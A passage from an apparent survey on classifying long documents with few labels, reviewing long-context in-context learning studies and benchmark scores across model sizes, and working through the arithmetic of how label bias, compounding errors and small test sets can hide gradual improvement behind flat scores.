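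### From ten examples to thousands

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025) tested models with about 7 billion parameters on prompts that held almost a whole training set. The five datasets contained short questions and requests and had 6 to 151 classes each. The software allowed the models to output only valid labels, which removes the likely cause of the zeros in LongICLBench.

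Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples. A version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token window gained 36.8 points on average when given 1,000 examples instead of 10. RAFT provides 50 labeled examples, which is near the low end of that range.

The next table gives the best accuracy Bertsch and colleagues obtained from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The first two columns of scores use randomly chosen labelled texts as examples. For the last column, a search program picked the examples that shared the most distinctive words with the text to be classified.

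| Dataset | Classes | 4,000-token window, random | 80,000-token window, random | 4,000-token window, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 |

A model of this size can thus handle 151 classes well if it has enough examples to consult. Qwen2.5, a newer model of similar size, reached 93.2 on Clinic-150. Such a model doesn't need a long window if a search program finds the right examples for it. But the search program had thousands of labelled texts to choose from, so the last column doesn't show that this works with few labels.

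Bertsch and colleagues then tested how the models use so many examples. Normally, a model's internal representation of each example can draw on everything earlier in the prompt. They restricted each example to nearby ones and a fixed block at the start, while the text to be classified could still draw on all of them. With blocks of 50 examples, Llama 2 kept 95% of its accuracy on Banking-77. They concluded that the model mostly retrieves relevant examples when it makes a prediction and doesn't work out a general rule from the whole set. If they are right, a larger window helps mainly by making a close match more likely, and fifty labelled documents on varied subjects may not include one.

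When there were few labeled examples, in-context learning usually beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. On most of the five datasets, full fine-tuning was the most accurate once it could use many more examples than fit in a prompt. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat in-context learning with the same number of examples. The fine-tuned system that overtook RAFT's crowd workers used a different model and method from those tested here.

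They also tried Discovery and found accuracy near zero at every prompt length. Low scores are expected on the shortest prompts, which had at most ten examples and so left out at least 164 of the 174 labels. But short prompts also leave out most of the labels on Clinic-150, where accuracy rose as examples were added. The lack of a similar rise on Discovery again suggests that the difficulty comes more from the task than from the prompt's length.

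Two larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), stopped improving on Clinic-150 fairly early. For these two, Bertsch and colleagues did not restrict the output to valid labels, and some of the early gain came from the models learning the labels' names.

### When each document is long

In *Beyond Token Limits*, Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025) sorted bills, laws, parliamentary speeches and media reports in five languages into 20 policy topics, such as health or defence. Each training set had 150,661 labelled texts. The 40,000 test documents all had at least 512 tokens. They measured performance with weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its frequency.

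Most of the models tested were encoders, which read text in both directions and produce a label instead of a continuation. XLM-RoBERTa reads up to 512 tokens and has a base version with 125 million parameters and a large version with 355 million. Longformer reads up to 4,096 tokens and saves computation by letting most tokens attend only to their neighbours, while a few selected tokens attend to the whole text.

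When Sebők and colleagues cut the documents to 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, Longformer scored .76 each time. The first 512 tokens were evidently enough to identify a document's topic in most cases. In a second comparison, they trained all the models on a mixture of short and long texts. The base XLM-RoBERTa scored .76, Longformer .79 and the large XLM-RoBERTa .83. The large XLM-RoBERTa beat Longformer even though it processed only the first 512 tokens. Since extra text had made no difference to Longformer's score, its lead over the base XLM-RoBERTa may have come from something other than its longer window.

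The training texts mattered about as much as model size. The base XLM-RoBERTa scored .69 after training only on texts shorter than 512 tokens and .75 after training only on longer ones. Its input was limited to 512 tokens per document in both cases, so the openings of long documents must differ from short texts in ways that a classifier has to learn.

Sebők and colleagues also prompted generative models, using samples of 500 documents in English and 500 in Hungarian:

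| Model | Labelled examples | English | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, base | 150,661 | .94 | .76 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, large | 150,661 | .98 | .81 |
| Longformer | 150,661 | .97 | .80 |
| Llama 3, 8B | none | .64 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | .64 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | none | .70 | .49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | one per topic | .72 | not tested |

The last figure comes from only 100 documents, so the gain of .02 may be noise. The fine-tuned scores may be slightly too high, because Sebők and colleagues used texts from the test set to decide when to stop training.

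They concluded that GPT models struggle to understand policy content in longer texts. Their results don't establish that, since the prompted models had at most 20 labelled examples and the encoders had 150,661. The codebook also contains conventions that nobody could guess from the topic names. For instance, a debate about the level of unemployment belongs under macroeconomics, not labour. Still, the results show no sign of a small model stuck at chance on long documents. All the prompted models scored far above chance for 20 classes, and an open model with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-3.5 Turbo with no examples.

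Whether 512 tokens are enough depends on where in the document the evidence is. *Length-Aware Multi-Kernel Transformer for Long Document Classification* (Han, Tsao and Huang, 2024) compared BERT models that saw only the first or the last 512 tokens with a Longformer that saw up to 4,096. The scores are micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all labels before computing precision and recall.

| Documents | Median tokens | First 512 | Last 512 | Up to 4,096 |
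|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of patients with diabetes | 608 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| European human-rights cases, violations found | 1,328 | 64.2 | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 2,022 | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.2 |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 7,673 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 74.3 |

Reading eight times as much text added only 0.4 points on the Supreme Court opinions, by far the longest documents, but 10.4 points on the discharge summaries. An opinion's subject is usually clear early on, and the classifier only has to name one of 14 issue areas. A discharge summary can have several of 50 diagnosis and procedure codes, and the evidence for any of them may be on a later page. Leaving out a few pages can therefore lower the score a lot on one task and hardly at all on another, whatever the size of the model.

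### Folktales in Irish and Scottish Gaelic

"Low-resource" can also refer to a language with little available text. Meaney, Alex and Lamb (2024), in *Evaluating and Adapting Large Language Models to Represent Folktales in Low-Resource Languages*, worked with 4,692 folktales in Irish and Scottish Gaelic. The Irish tales average about 1,800 words. One task was to sort tales into four types (magic, jokes, animal tales and other ordinary tales), and the other was to predict the gender of the storyteller, who was male in about 83% of cases. They trained on 70% of the tales, roughly 1,800 for the sorting task, so labels were much more plentiful than in RAFT.

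They fine-tuned three multilingual encoders (mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and LaBSE) and a fourth, gaBERT, trained only on Irish text. They compared these with a plurality baseline, which they call a dummy classifier, and a support vector machine, an older method that finds a boundary between classes. The support vector machine took as input how often each word occurred in a tale. The scores are weighted F1.

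| Model | Tale type, first 512 tokens | Tale type, up to 4,096 tokens | Gender, first 512 tokens | Gender, up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gaBERT | .56 | .67 | .89 | .89 |
| LaBSE | .62 | .65 | .89 | .90 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | .43 | .48 | .66 | .80 |
| mBERT | .40 | .43 | .81 | .88 |

The dummy classifier scored .37 on tale type and .73 on gender. Meaney and colleagues write that neither mBERT nor XLM-RoBERTa beat it on gender, but in their results table only XLM-RoBERTa scored below it. On tale type, both models scored barely above the dummy and never correctly identified an ordinary or an animal tale, the two rarest types.

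The support vector machine scored .68 and .90, beating every encoder in the table on tale type. The only system that did better on tale type, at .69, was gaBERT with a longer window and extra training on other folktales before any training on labels. As with AdaBoost on RAFT's reading-level task, a program that counted words had the advantage of using the whole text. The support vector machine also trained in seconds, while the encoders with longer windows took over half an hour.

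Window length explains part of the encoders' low scores, since gaBERT gained .11 on tale type from the longer window alone. But XLM-RoBERTa scored only .48 with that window, while LaBSE scored .62 without it, so how well a model handled the language probably mattered more. More labels helped little, and gaBERT did almost as well on tale type with a tenth of the training tales as with all of them. XLM-RoBERTa had worked well for Sebők and colleagues on policy documents, so its score near the dummy baseline here reflects the particular languages and training data rather than a general inability of small models to classify long texts.

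### How much ability a model loses as inputs grow

A low score on long inputs may mean that length confuses the model, or that it would have done badly on short ones too. *100-LongBench* (2025) separates the two. It takes a model's average score on inputs of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens as its base ability $B$, and expresses the score $S$ on longer inputs as a relative change:

$$\text{LongScore} = \frac{S - B}{B}.$$

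Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters had a base ability of 59.1 and averaged 40.7 on inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, a loss of 31%. It had the highest scores of the five models tested on both short and long inputs, but ranked fourth by LongScore. Its high scores on long inputs came from its high base ability. The test put this model at some disadvantage, because the testers had to extend its original context window of 32,000 tokens.

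Newer models also do worse on long inputs. In *CL-bench* (2026), models must learn unfamiliar material from the prompt and apply it. Most solved 25 to 35% of the tasks when the input had up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10% when it had more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on these longer inputs, solving 16.2%. Letting models reason more before answering helped more on long inputs than on short ones. However, the tasks differ at each length, and those with more material to learn may be harder for other reasons.

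### One model family from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters

To test whether size itself produces a threshold, researchers need several sizes of one model with similar training and the same context window. The closest published series is Qwen3.5, which Alibaba's Qwen group released in early 2026. Even the four smallest models have windows of 262,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026).

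The relevant test is LongBench v2, which has 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 2 million words. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The table also gives scores on AA-LCR, another long-document test, in which models write their own answers, so guessing earns almost nothing. Some of the larger models use only part of their parameters for each token.

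| Qwen3.5 model | Parameters used per token | LongBench v2 | AA-LCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | all | 26.1 | 4.7 |
| 2B | all | 38.7 | 25.6 |
| 4B | all | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 9B | all | 55.2 | 63.0 |
| 27B | all | 60.6 | 66.1 |
| 35B | 3B | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| 122B | 10B | 60.2 | 66.9 |
| 397B | 17B | 63.2 | 68.7 |

Only the smallest model is at chance on LongBench v2. The next one is about seven standard errors above chance, and the gains then shrink as the models grow. We can't tell from one point at chance followed by a steady rise whether the ability appeared suddenly. That would require testing several models below 2 billion parameters. The shape of the curve also depends on the test. Moving from the smallest model to 2 billion parameters, and then to 4 billion, adds 12.6 and 11.3 points on LongBench v2, but 20.9 and 31.4 points on AA-LCR.

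The size at which scores rise above chance also depends on the model's generation. Qwen3-1.7B, an earlier model from the same group, scored 26.5 on LongBench v2, though it is nearly as large as the 2-billion-parameter model that scored 38.7. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 55.2, while an older Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 54.8, according to Qwen's documentation for the different sizes. *LongBench Pro* (2026) tested 46 models and similarly found that training a model specifically for long inputs improved its understanding of them more than adding parameters did.

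The best scores on LongBench v2 are still well short of perfect. Alibaba Cloud lists 68.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, 64.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54.5 for GPT-5.2. These were the frontier models of early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Human experts with a 15-minute limit scored 53.7. GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, so even among recent systems, scores on this test do not simply reflect general ability.

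There appears to be no clean comparison of model sizes for classifying long documents from few labels. Most of the questions about long texts in LongBench v2 do not involve classification from labelled examples. LongICLBench and Bertsch and colleagues' experiments use short texts and barely vary model size. Sebők and colleagues compare two sizes of one encoder on long documents, but with 150,661 labels.

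The missing experiment is now fairly easy to run. Fifty labelled documents of 500 words each are far too much text for GPT-3's context window, but they would fill only about a seventh of the window of even the smallest Qwen3.5 model. Someone could give all eight model sizes the same fifty complete documents and record the probability of each label as well as the answer. Until someone does this, the only evidence of how size affects this task comes from related tasks and the old RAFT scores.

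## How gradual improvement can leave a score flat: the arithmetic

Arithmetic shows when a model can improve while its score stays near chance, and how much improvement the score can hide. Errors can compound over a long answer or over the facts in a long document. A bias towards one label can cancel out what a model has learned, and noise in a small test set can hide a real gain. Compounding over a long answer is the best-known explanation, but it barely applies when the answer is a one-word label.

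### Long answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a model's loss per token. They suppose that it falls as a power law $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha$ is negative and $c$ is the size at which the loss equals 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so that probability is

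$$p(N) = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big).$$

Now suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and counts only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{L} = \exp\!\big(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\big).$$

The table shows this calculation for invented values, $c$ = 1 billion and $\alpha = -0.5$. The last column gives the expected number of wrong tokens in a ten-token answer, $L(1-p)$, which is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues call the token edit distance.

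| Parameters | One token right | All five right | All ten right | Wrong tokens out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 6.3 |
| 10 billion | 73% | 21% | 4% | 2.7 |
| 100 billion | 90% | 61% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 97% | 85% | 73% | 0.3 |

As the model grows from 1 to 10 billion parameters, the share of tokens it gets right rises from about 40% to more than 70%. The share of ten-token answers it gets completely right rises only from zero to 4%, which would look like a flat line on a graph.

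The ten-token column repeats the one-token column two rows further down, because requiring $L$ correct tokens has the same effect in the formula as multiplying $c$ by $L^{1/|\alpha|}$, which is 100 here. On a logarithmic size axis, the curve for long answers is therefore the curve for short ones shifted to the right, and no steeper. The models people test may all fall on its flat left end. The size of the shift depends heavily on $\alpha$. Reaching the same score on five-token answers as on one-token answers takes a model 25 times larger when $\alpha = -0.5$, and 625 times larger when $\alpha = -0.25$.

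Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, and later measurements depart from the formula in both directions. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 and four other models repeat one simple operation many times, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. A constant error rate per step did not fit any of their 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed faster than the formula predicts, at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 steps. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found the opposite in chains of 20 software tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the tasks individually, so the formula predicts that it would complete $0.949^{20} \approx 35\%$ of the full chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from the grading,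 which did not check every earlier step.

For a one-word label, $L = 1$, so there is only one probability and nothing to multiply. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) proves that a model that gets each of $k$ fields right with probability $s$ gets the whole answer right with probability $s^k$, which equals $s$ when there is only one field. The paper also tests nine language models on six problems that require two correct numbers and five that have a single field. Eight models solved none of the two-number problems, and the ninth solved all six. Every model solved at least three of the five single-field problems. The model that succeeded on the two-number problems had 14 billion parameters and one of those that failed had 27 billion, so size did not determine the result. With so few problems, the test illustrates the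 arithmetic but is weak evidence about models in general.

This supports Wei and colleagues' 2022 objection that partial credit cannot explain sudden jumps on classification tasks. Tests that require several decisions at once can be exceptions. For instance, a hospital discharge summary may have five diagnosis codes. A model that finds each code with probability .8 finds all five in only 33% of cases, so a score that required the complete set would hide most of its ability. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using micro-F1, which gives credit for each code.

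Scoring a class name with several tokens, such as "lost or stolen card", also involves multiplying probabilities, but the effect is usually mild because the rest of the name is easy to predict after the first word or two. Comparing names of different lengths is a bigger problem. If every token has a probability of .5, a one-token name gets .5 and a three-token name gets .125, whatever the text is about. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats such distortions as a separate kind of label bias.

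### Several facts in one document

Errors could also multiply on the input side, before the model chooses a label. Suppose that a document belongs to one of three classes, and that a reader needs $k$ separate facts from it to tell which. A model finds each fact with probability $p$, independently of the others. If it finds all of them it gives the right label, and if it misses any it guesses. Its accuracy is then

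$$p^k + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 - p^k\right) = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,p^k.$$

| Chance of finding each fact | One fact needed | Three facts needed | Eight facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .67 | .42 | .34 |
| .80 | .87 | .67 | .45 |
| .90 | .93 | .82 | .62 |
| .95 | .97 | .90 | .78 |

With eight facts, a model that finds each one with probability .50 scores .34, almost the same as guessing. Improving from .50 to .80 on each fact adds 11 points of accuracy, while improving from .80 to .95, a gain half as large, adds another 33. A steady gain in reading ability would therefore look like a long plateau followed by a rise, even though the answer is a single word.

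This is only a hypothesis about how models handle long documents, and it needs a different test from the other explanations. If a model truly guesses whenever it misses a fact, the probabilities it gives the labels will also stay near one third, so measuring them would reveal no hidden progress. An experimenter would have to ask the model about each fact separately and check whether those answers improve while accuracy on the final label stays at chance.

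The formula is also a worst case. Seven facts out of eight would usually favour one class, so a model that missed the eighth could still do better than a random guess. Documents also differ in difficulty, which makes progress visible earlier. Suppose that a model finds every fact in half of the documents and finds each fact with probability .6 in the others. It finds 80% of the facts on average, but its accuracy is .67, compared with .45 in the table for a uniform .80.

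Most of RAFT's long tasks do not seem to need many facts at once. One sentence can be enough to label an impact statement. An article's reading level shows in many weak clues, so more text helps by supplying more of them. If each clue independently points to the right one of two levels 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 73% of the time with nine clues and 85% of the time with 25.

Screening papers for a review comes closest, because a paper must meet several conditions to pass. If a model has a .8 probability of recognising each of four conditions, it would recognise all four in 41% of the papers that should pass. But one failed condition is enough to reject a paper, so the multiplication affects only the 60 or so relevant papers among more than two thousand.

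### A leaning towards one label

Language models often favour one label regardless of the text. *Beyond Performance* (2024) calls this label bias and lists possible influences, including the label names, the choice and order of examples in the prompt, and the general character of the texts. A strong enough bias can keep accuracy at chance even as the model gets much better at telling the classes apart.

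To see how, take two equally common labels, A and B. For each text $x$, let $D(x)$ be the log-probability of A minus the log-probability of B. The model answers A when $D$ is above zero. Suppose that $D$ varies from text to text with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is $+\mu$ for texts that belong to A and $-\mu$ for texts that belong to B, so $\mu$ measures how well the model separates the two classes. A bias $b$ towards A adds the same amount to $D$ for every text. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the model labels a share $\Phi(\mu+b)$ of the A texts correctly and a share $\Phi(\mu-b)$ of the B texts. Its accuracy is the average of the two:

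$$\text{Accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(\mu+b) + \Phi(\mu-b)\big].$$

| Separation $\mu$ | Accuracy, no bias | Accuracy, $b = 1$ | Accuracy, $b = 3$ | Share of texts labelled A, $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .50 | .50 | >99% |
| 0.5 | .69 | .62 | .50 | >99% |
| 1 | .84 | .74 | .51 | 99% |
| 2 | .98 | .92 | .58 | 92% |
| 3 | >.99 | .99 | .75 | 75% |
| 4 | >.99 | >.99 | .92 | 58% |

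A model with $\mu = 1$ would be right 84% of the time without a bias. With a bias of 3, it is right 51% of the time because it calls nearly everything A. At the same bias, accuracy rises from 58% to 92% as $\mu$ doubles from 2 to 4. Accuracy rises fastest around $\mu = b$, so the position of the steep part of the curve depends on the bias as well as the ability. Better label names that reduced $b$ from 3 to 1 would raise the accuracy of the model with $\mu = 1$ from 51% to 74% without any change to its weights.

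Psychologists have long used the same mathematics, under the name of signal detection theory, to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily the person gives one answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models. The hit rate $H$ is here the share of A texts that the model labels A, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of B texts that it labels A. With $z$ as the inverse of $\Phi$, sensitivity and criterion are

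$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

In the notation above, $d' = 2\mu$ and $c = -b$ (this $c$ is unrelated to the constant in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula). A model that calls 98% of toxic comments toxic, but also 84% of harmless ones, has an accuracy of 57% on a balanced test. Its sensitivity is about 1.06, and a model with the same sensitivity and no bias would reach about 70%. *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, a study of listeners who had to identify warning sounds, reports this unbiased accuracy alongside the raw proportion correct, because the raw figure depends on the listener's bias.

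A constant bias raises $D$ by the same amount for every text, so it leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. In this model the AUC is $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,\mu)$, which is .92 for $\mu = 1$, even when the bias keeps accuracy at .51. *Represented but misread* (2026) inverts this relation to calculate $d'$ from the AUC when it tests how well language models distinguish AI-written texts from human ones. It checks that the theory fits by swapping the order of the two answers and by telling the models that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Both changes should shift the bias but not the sensitivity.

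A constant bias towards "toxic" or "harmless" cannot explain why the smaller Gopher models had an AUC of about .5 or less on toxic comments. Either those models had almost no usable signal, or their bias varied from comment to comment.

Biases of this size do occur. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J random words from a collection of tweets and asked whether the result was hateful or neutral. GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of .95 and "neutral" .05. With random English words it had no preference. A ratio of .95 to .05 is a difference of 2.9 in log-probability, which would mean $b \approx 2.9$ if $D$ had a standard deviation of 1 on real tweets, although Fei and colleagues did not measure that spread. Across 24 classification datasets, GPT-J rarely beat guessing on those whose vocabulary biased it most.

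Fei and colleagues ran versions of GPT-3 with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on three tasks with strong label bias, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones until the researchers corrected for the bias. On these tasks, $\mu$ apparently had not overtaken $b$ even at 175 billion parameters. Label bias can thus explain why a score stays flat, but when a score rises at some size, we must also explain why $\mu$ overtook $b$ there.

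A misleading feature of the text can affect accuracy in the same way as a preference for one label. Suppose alarming words push a model towards "mentions a harmful application", but half of the time they refer to an existing harm that the research would solve. The push then helps on half of the texts and hurts on the other half. If its strength is $b$, accuracy follows the same formula as before. The model would use both labels equally often, so counting its answers would not reveal the problem. The AUC would also fall, from .92 to .71 for $\mu = 1$ and $b = 3$.

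### Why choosing the top label does not create a floor by itself

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the usual multiple-choice score as a step function of the label probabilities. This is true for a single text, but a benchmark averages over many texts, and the right label becomes the most probable one at different model sizes for different texts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes two cases. If every text has the same hidden score $z$, the benchmark score jumps from 0 to 1 when $z$ passes the threshold $\tau$. If the hidden scores vary, the benchmark score is $P(Z > \tau)$, the share of texts above the threshold.

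The flat stretch comes from the bias, not from the rule of choosing the most probable label. In the table's column for unbiased labels, which includes variation, accuracy rises fastest at the start, by about .04 for the first 0.1 of $\mu$. With a bias of 3, the same improvement adds less than .0005, about 90 times less (the ratio is $e^{b^2/2}$).

The same holds for the earlier example, where the model's probability for the correct answer "yes" rises from .20 to .45 but it still answers "no". If this happens on most of the texts where "yes" is right, the model must be biased towards "no". Without that bias, a model that had learned anything about how the classes differ would give "yes" a probability above .50 on many of those texts. So when a model scores at chance on a large test with two balanced labels and uses both equally often, the rule for choosing a label is a poor explanation for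 the score. Other possible explanations include a misleading cue, a need to combine several facts, and a real lack of ability.

Zhao describes another way an average can stay flat, even without a bias. A benchmark may mix easy and hard texts, and models may get worse on one and better on the other. If accuracy on the easy half falls from .80 to .70 while accuracy on the hard half rises from .30 to .40, the average stays at .55. Separate scores for each half would show the change.

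### Noise in small test sets

Even when the average score does rise, the test may be too small to show it. For a true accuracy $a$ and $n$ independent texts, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

| RAFT task | Test texts | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statements | 150 | ±8.0 points |
| OneStopEnglish | 516 | ±4.3 points |
| AI safety research | 1,639 | ±2.4 points |
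| Review inclusion | 2,243 | ±2.1 points |

These margins are for accuracy. RAFT uses macro-F1, whose margin is similar when the classes are about equally common but much wider when one is rare. On the review task, the share of relevant papers that a classifier finds is measured on only about 62 papers, so its margin is up to ±12 points.

Suppose four models of increasing size have true accuracies of 50, 52, 54 and 56% on a two-class task with 150 test texts. All four are within 8 points of guessing, so the typical graph would show four points scattered around the chance line. A test of that size would detect the 52% model as better than chance only about 7% of the time. Detecting it with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 4,900 texts. Detecting a five-point gain over chance takes about 780 texts, and a ten-point gain about 190. Distinguishing a 52% model from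 a 50% model takes about 9,800 texts for each if they are tested on different texts. Fewer may be enough if they are tested on the same ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a related point about answers of several tokens, where guesses are almost never right. A model that gets 0.7% of such answers right has about an even chance of scoring exactly zero on 100 questions. Adding questions solves this fairly quickly, because a few correct answers are good evidence of some ability. In a two-class task, a guesser gets half of the texts right on average, and these lucky answers make the score noisy. On 150 texts, the smallest possible change in the score is two thirds of a point, but the standard error is four points.

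Noise and label bias can also combine to hide improvement. With a bias of 3, doubling the separation from $\mu = 1$ to $\mu = 2$ raises accuracy from .51 to .58, and on 150 texts both scores are within the margin around chance. But noise scatters scores in both directions, so it cannot explain a later rise of 20 or 30 points on a test of this size.

### The best of ten prompts

Researchers often try several prompts and report the best result. This raises the score that guessing can earn. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of $t$ prompts with the best of $t$ random guessers. Let $F(j)$ be the probability that one guesser gets at most $j$ of the $n$ texts right. The best of $t$ independent guessers gets at most $j$ right with probability $F(j)^t$, so its expected accuracy is

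$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n} j\,\big[F(j)^t - F(j-1)^t\big].$$

For ten prompts and 100 texts with two balanced labels, this gives a baseline of .575 instead of .50. With 1,000 texts, raising the baseline that far would take more than 10,000 prompts.

RAFT's training sets are smaller still, with 50 examples each. With two labels and ten prompts, the baseline is about .61. A single guesser gets at least 30 of the 50 right about 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten does so is $1 - 0.899^{10}$, or 66%. To beat guessing at the 5% significance level, a single prompt needs 32 correct answers (64%) and the best of ten needs 35 (70%). If developers tried more prompts on a large model than on a small one, the large model could appear to succeed even though both were guessing.

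Yauney and Mimno applied this correction to six models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 BIG-bench tasks, with up to 200 choices of examples for the prompt. In 255 of 288 experiments the best prompt beat the ordinary chance level, but 56 of those results, or 22%, did not beat the best of an equal number of random guessers. The correction may be somewhat too strict because it assumes that the guessers are independent, while different prompts often lead the same model to similar answers. A model that gave every text the same label under all ten prompts would gain nothing from the extra attempts.

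The higher baseline applies only to the texts that researchers used to choose the prompt. GPT-3's scores on RAFT's private test sets therefore do not need this correction, but the prompt comparisons on the fifty labelled examples do. On OneStopEnglish, which has three labels, the best of ten guessers would average about .44. GPT-3's best prompt still scored higher, at .528.

The same calculation applies to the highest of several scores, such as GPT-J's 62.5% on OneStopEnglish, the highest of 30 in HELM. If HELM used 40 texts, as its other scores suggest, the best of 30 guessers would score about 49% on average, and the chance that any of them reached 62.5% would be about 0.5%. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, is therefore very unlikely to have been only guessing.

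## Re-scoring the same models with finer measures

Arithmetic can only show what a score might hide. Researchers can check what it actually hid by re-scoring the same models on the same questions with a different measure. Several groups have done this, mostly with multiple-choice questions and short written answers. Small models often look better under a finer measure, but some finer measures also reward things that have little to do with the task, such as being less confident or knowing what form an answer should take. This is a particular problem in classification.

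### Loss on six tasks with flat scores

Wei and colleagues made an early check of this kind in their 2022 survey of emergent abilities. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA models scored close to random up to about 27 billion parameters. Three tasks required a written answer, such as unscrambling a word, and three were multiple choice. For each task they calculated the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. The loss fell on all six tasks while the scores stayed flat, so the small models were improving with size.

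On the multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues also tracked the loss on the wrong answers. As models grew, the loss fell for both the right and wrong answers, even though one would expect probability to move from the wrong answers to the right one. The two losses separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give less extreme probabilities, so they less often give any answer a probability close to zero.

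The table shows how much this can matter, using an invented example with two equally common labels. It also gives the Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability assigned to the correct label. Lower is better for both measures.

| Probabilities given to the two labels | How often the favoured label is right | Cross-entropy loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
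| .99 and .01 | 50% | 2.31 | .49 |
| .60 and .40 | 50% | .71 | .26 |
| .50 and .50 | no favourite | .69 | .25 |
| .60 and .40 | 60% | .67 | .24 |

A model that moves from the top row to the second has learned nothing about the texts, yet its loss falls by more than two thirds. If it then learns enough to be right 60% of the time, its loss falls by only another .04. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is getting better at telling two classes apart. The loss proves that the model uses the text only when it is below .69, the value for ignoring the text and giving both labels a probability of .50.

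People often cite the survey's loss curves as evidence of hidden progress. This is reasonable for the written answers, since a model has to learn something to make one particular string of characters more probable. On the multiple-choice tasks, though, the small models may mostly have become less overconfident. The evidence is also thin because it covers only three tasks, one of which has 32 questions.

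### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and the Brier score

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues tested their mathematical model on four versions of GPT-3 that had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy jumped with size when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

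They also kept accuracy as the measure and generated more test questions. On the larger test, even the smallest model gave completely correct answers more often than chance, which the original tests had been too small to detect. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as the formula predicts. These results are stronger evidence than the edit distances because the definition of success stayed the same.

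To see whether the same explanation applied more widely, they examined published BIG-Bench results. They used an emergence score from the benchmark's creators, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next:

$$\text{Emergence} = \frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}},$$

where $y_i$ is the performance of the $i$-th model in order of size, and the sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Scores of .25, .25, .26, .25 and .60 give an emergence of 35. A steadier rise between the same end points, through .34, .42 and .51, gives about 4.

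At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics had any results with high emergence. In a separate list that the survey's lead author had annotated by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, Exact String Match and Multiple Choice Grade. The first requires the whole answer to be correct, and the second requires the correct option to have the highest probability.

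The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics. If most tasks use them, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that many tasks have several metrics and that the jumps don't appear under the others. The two metrics also work differently, since only exact match makes longer answers more likely to be marked wrong.

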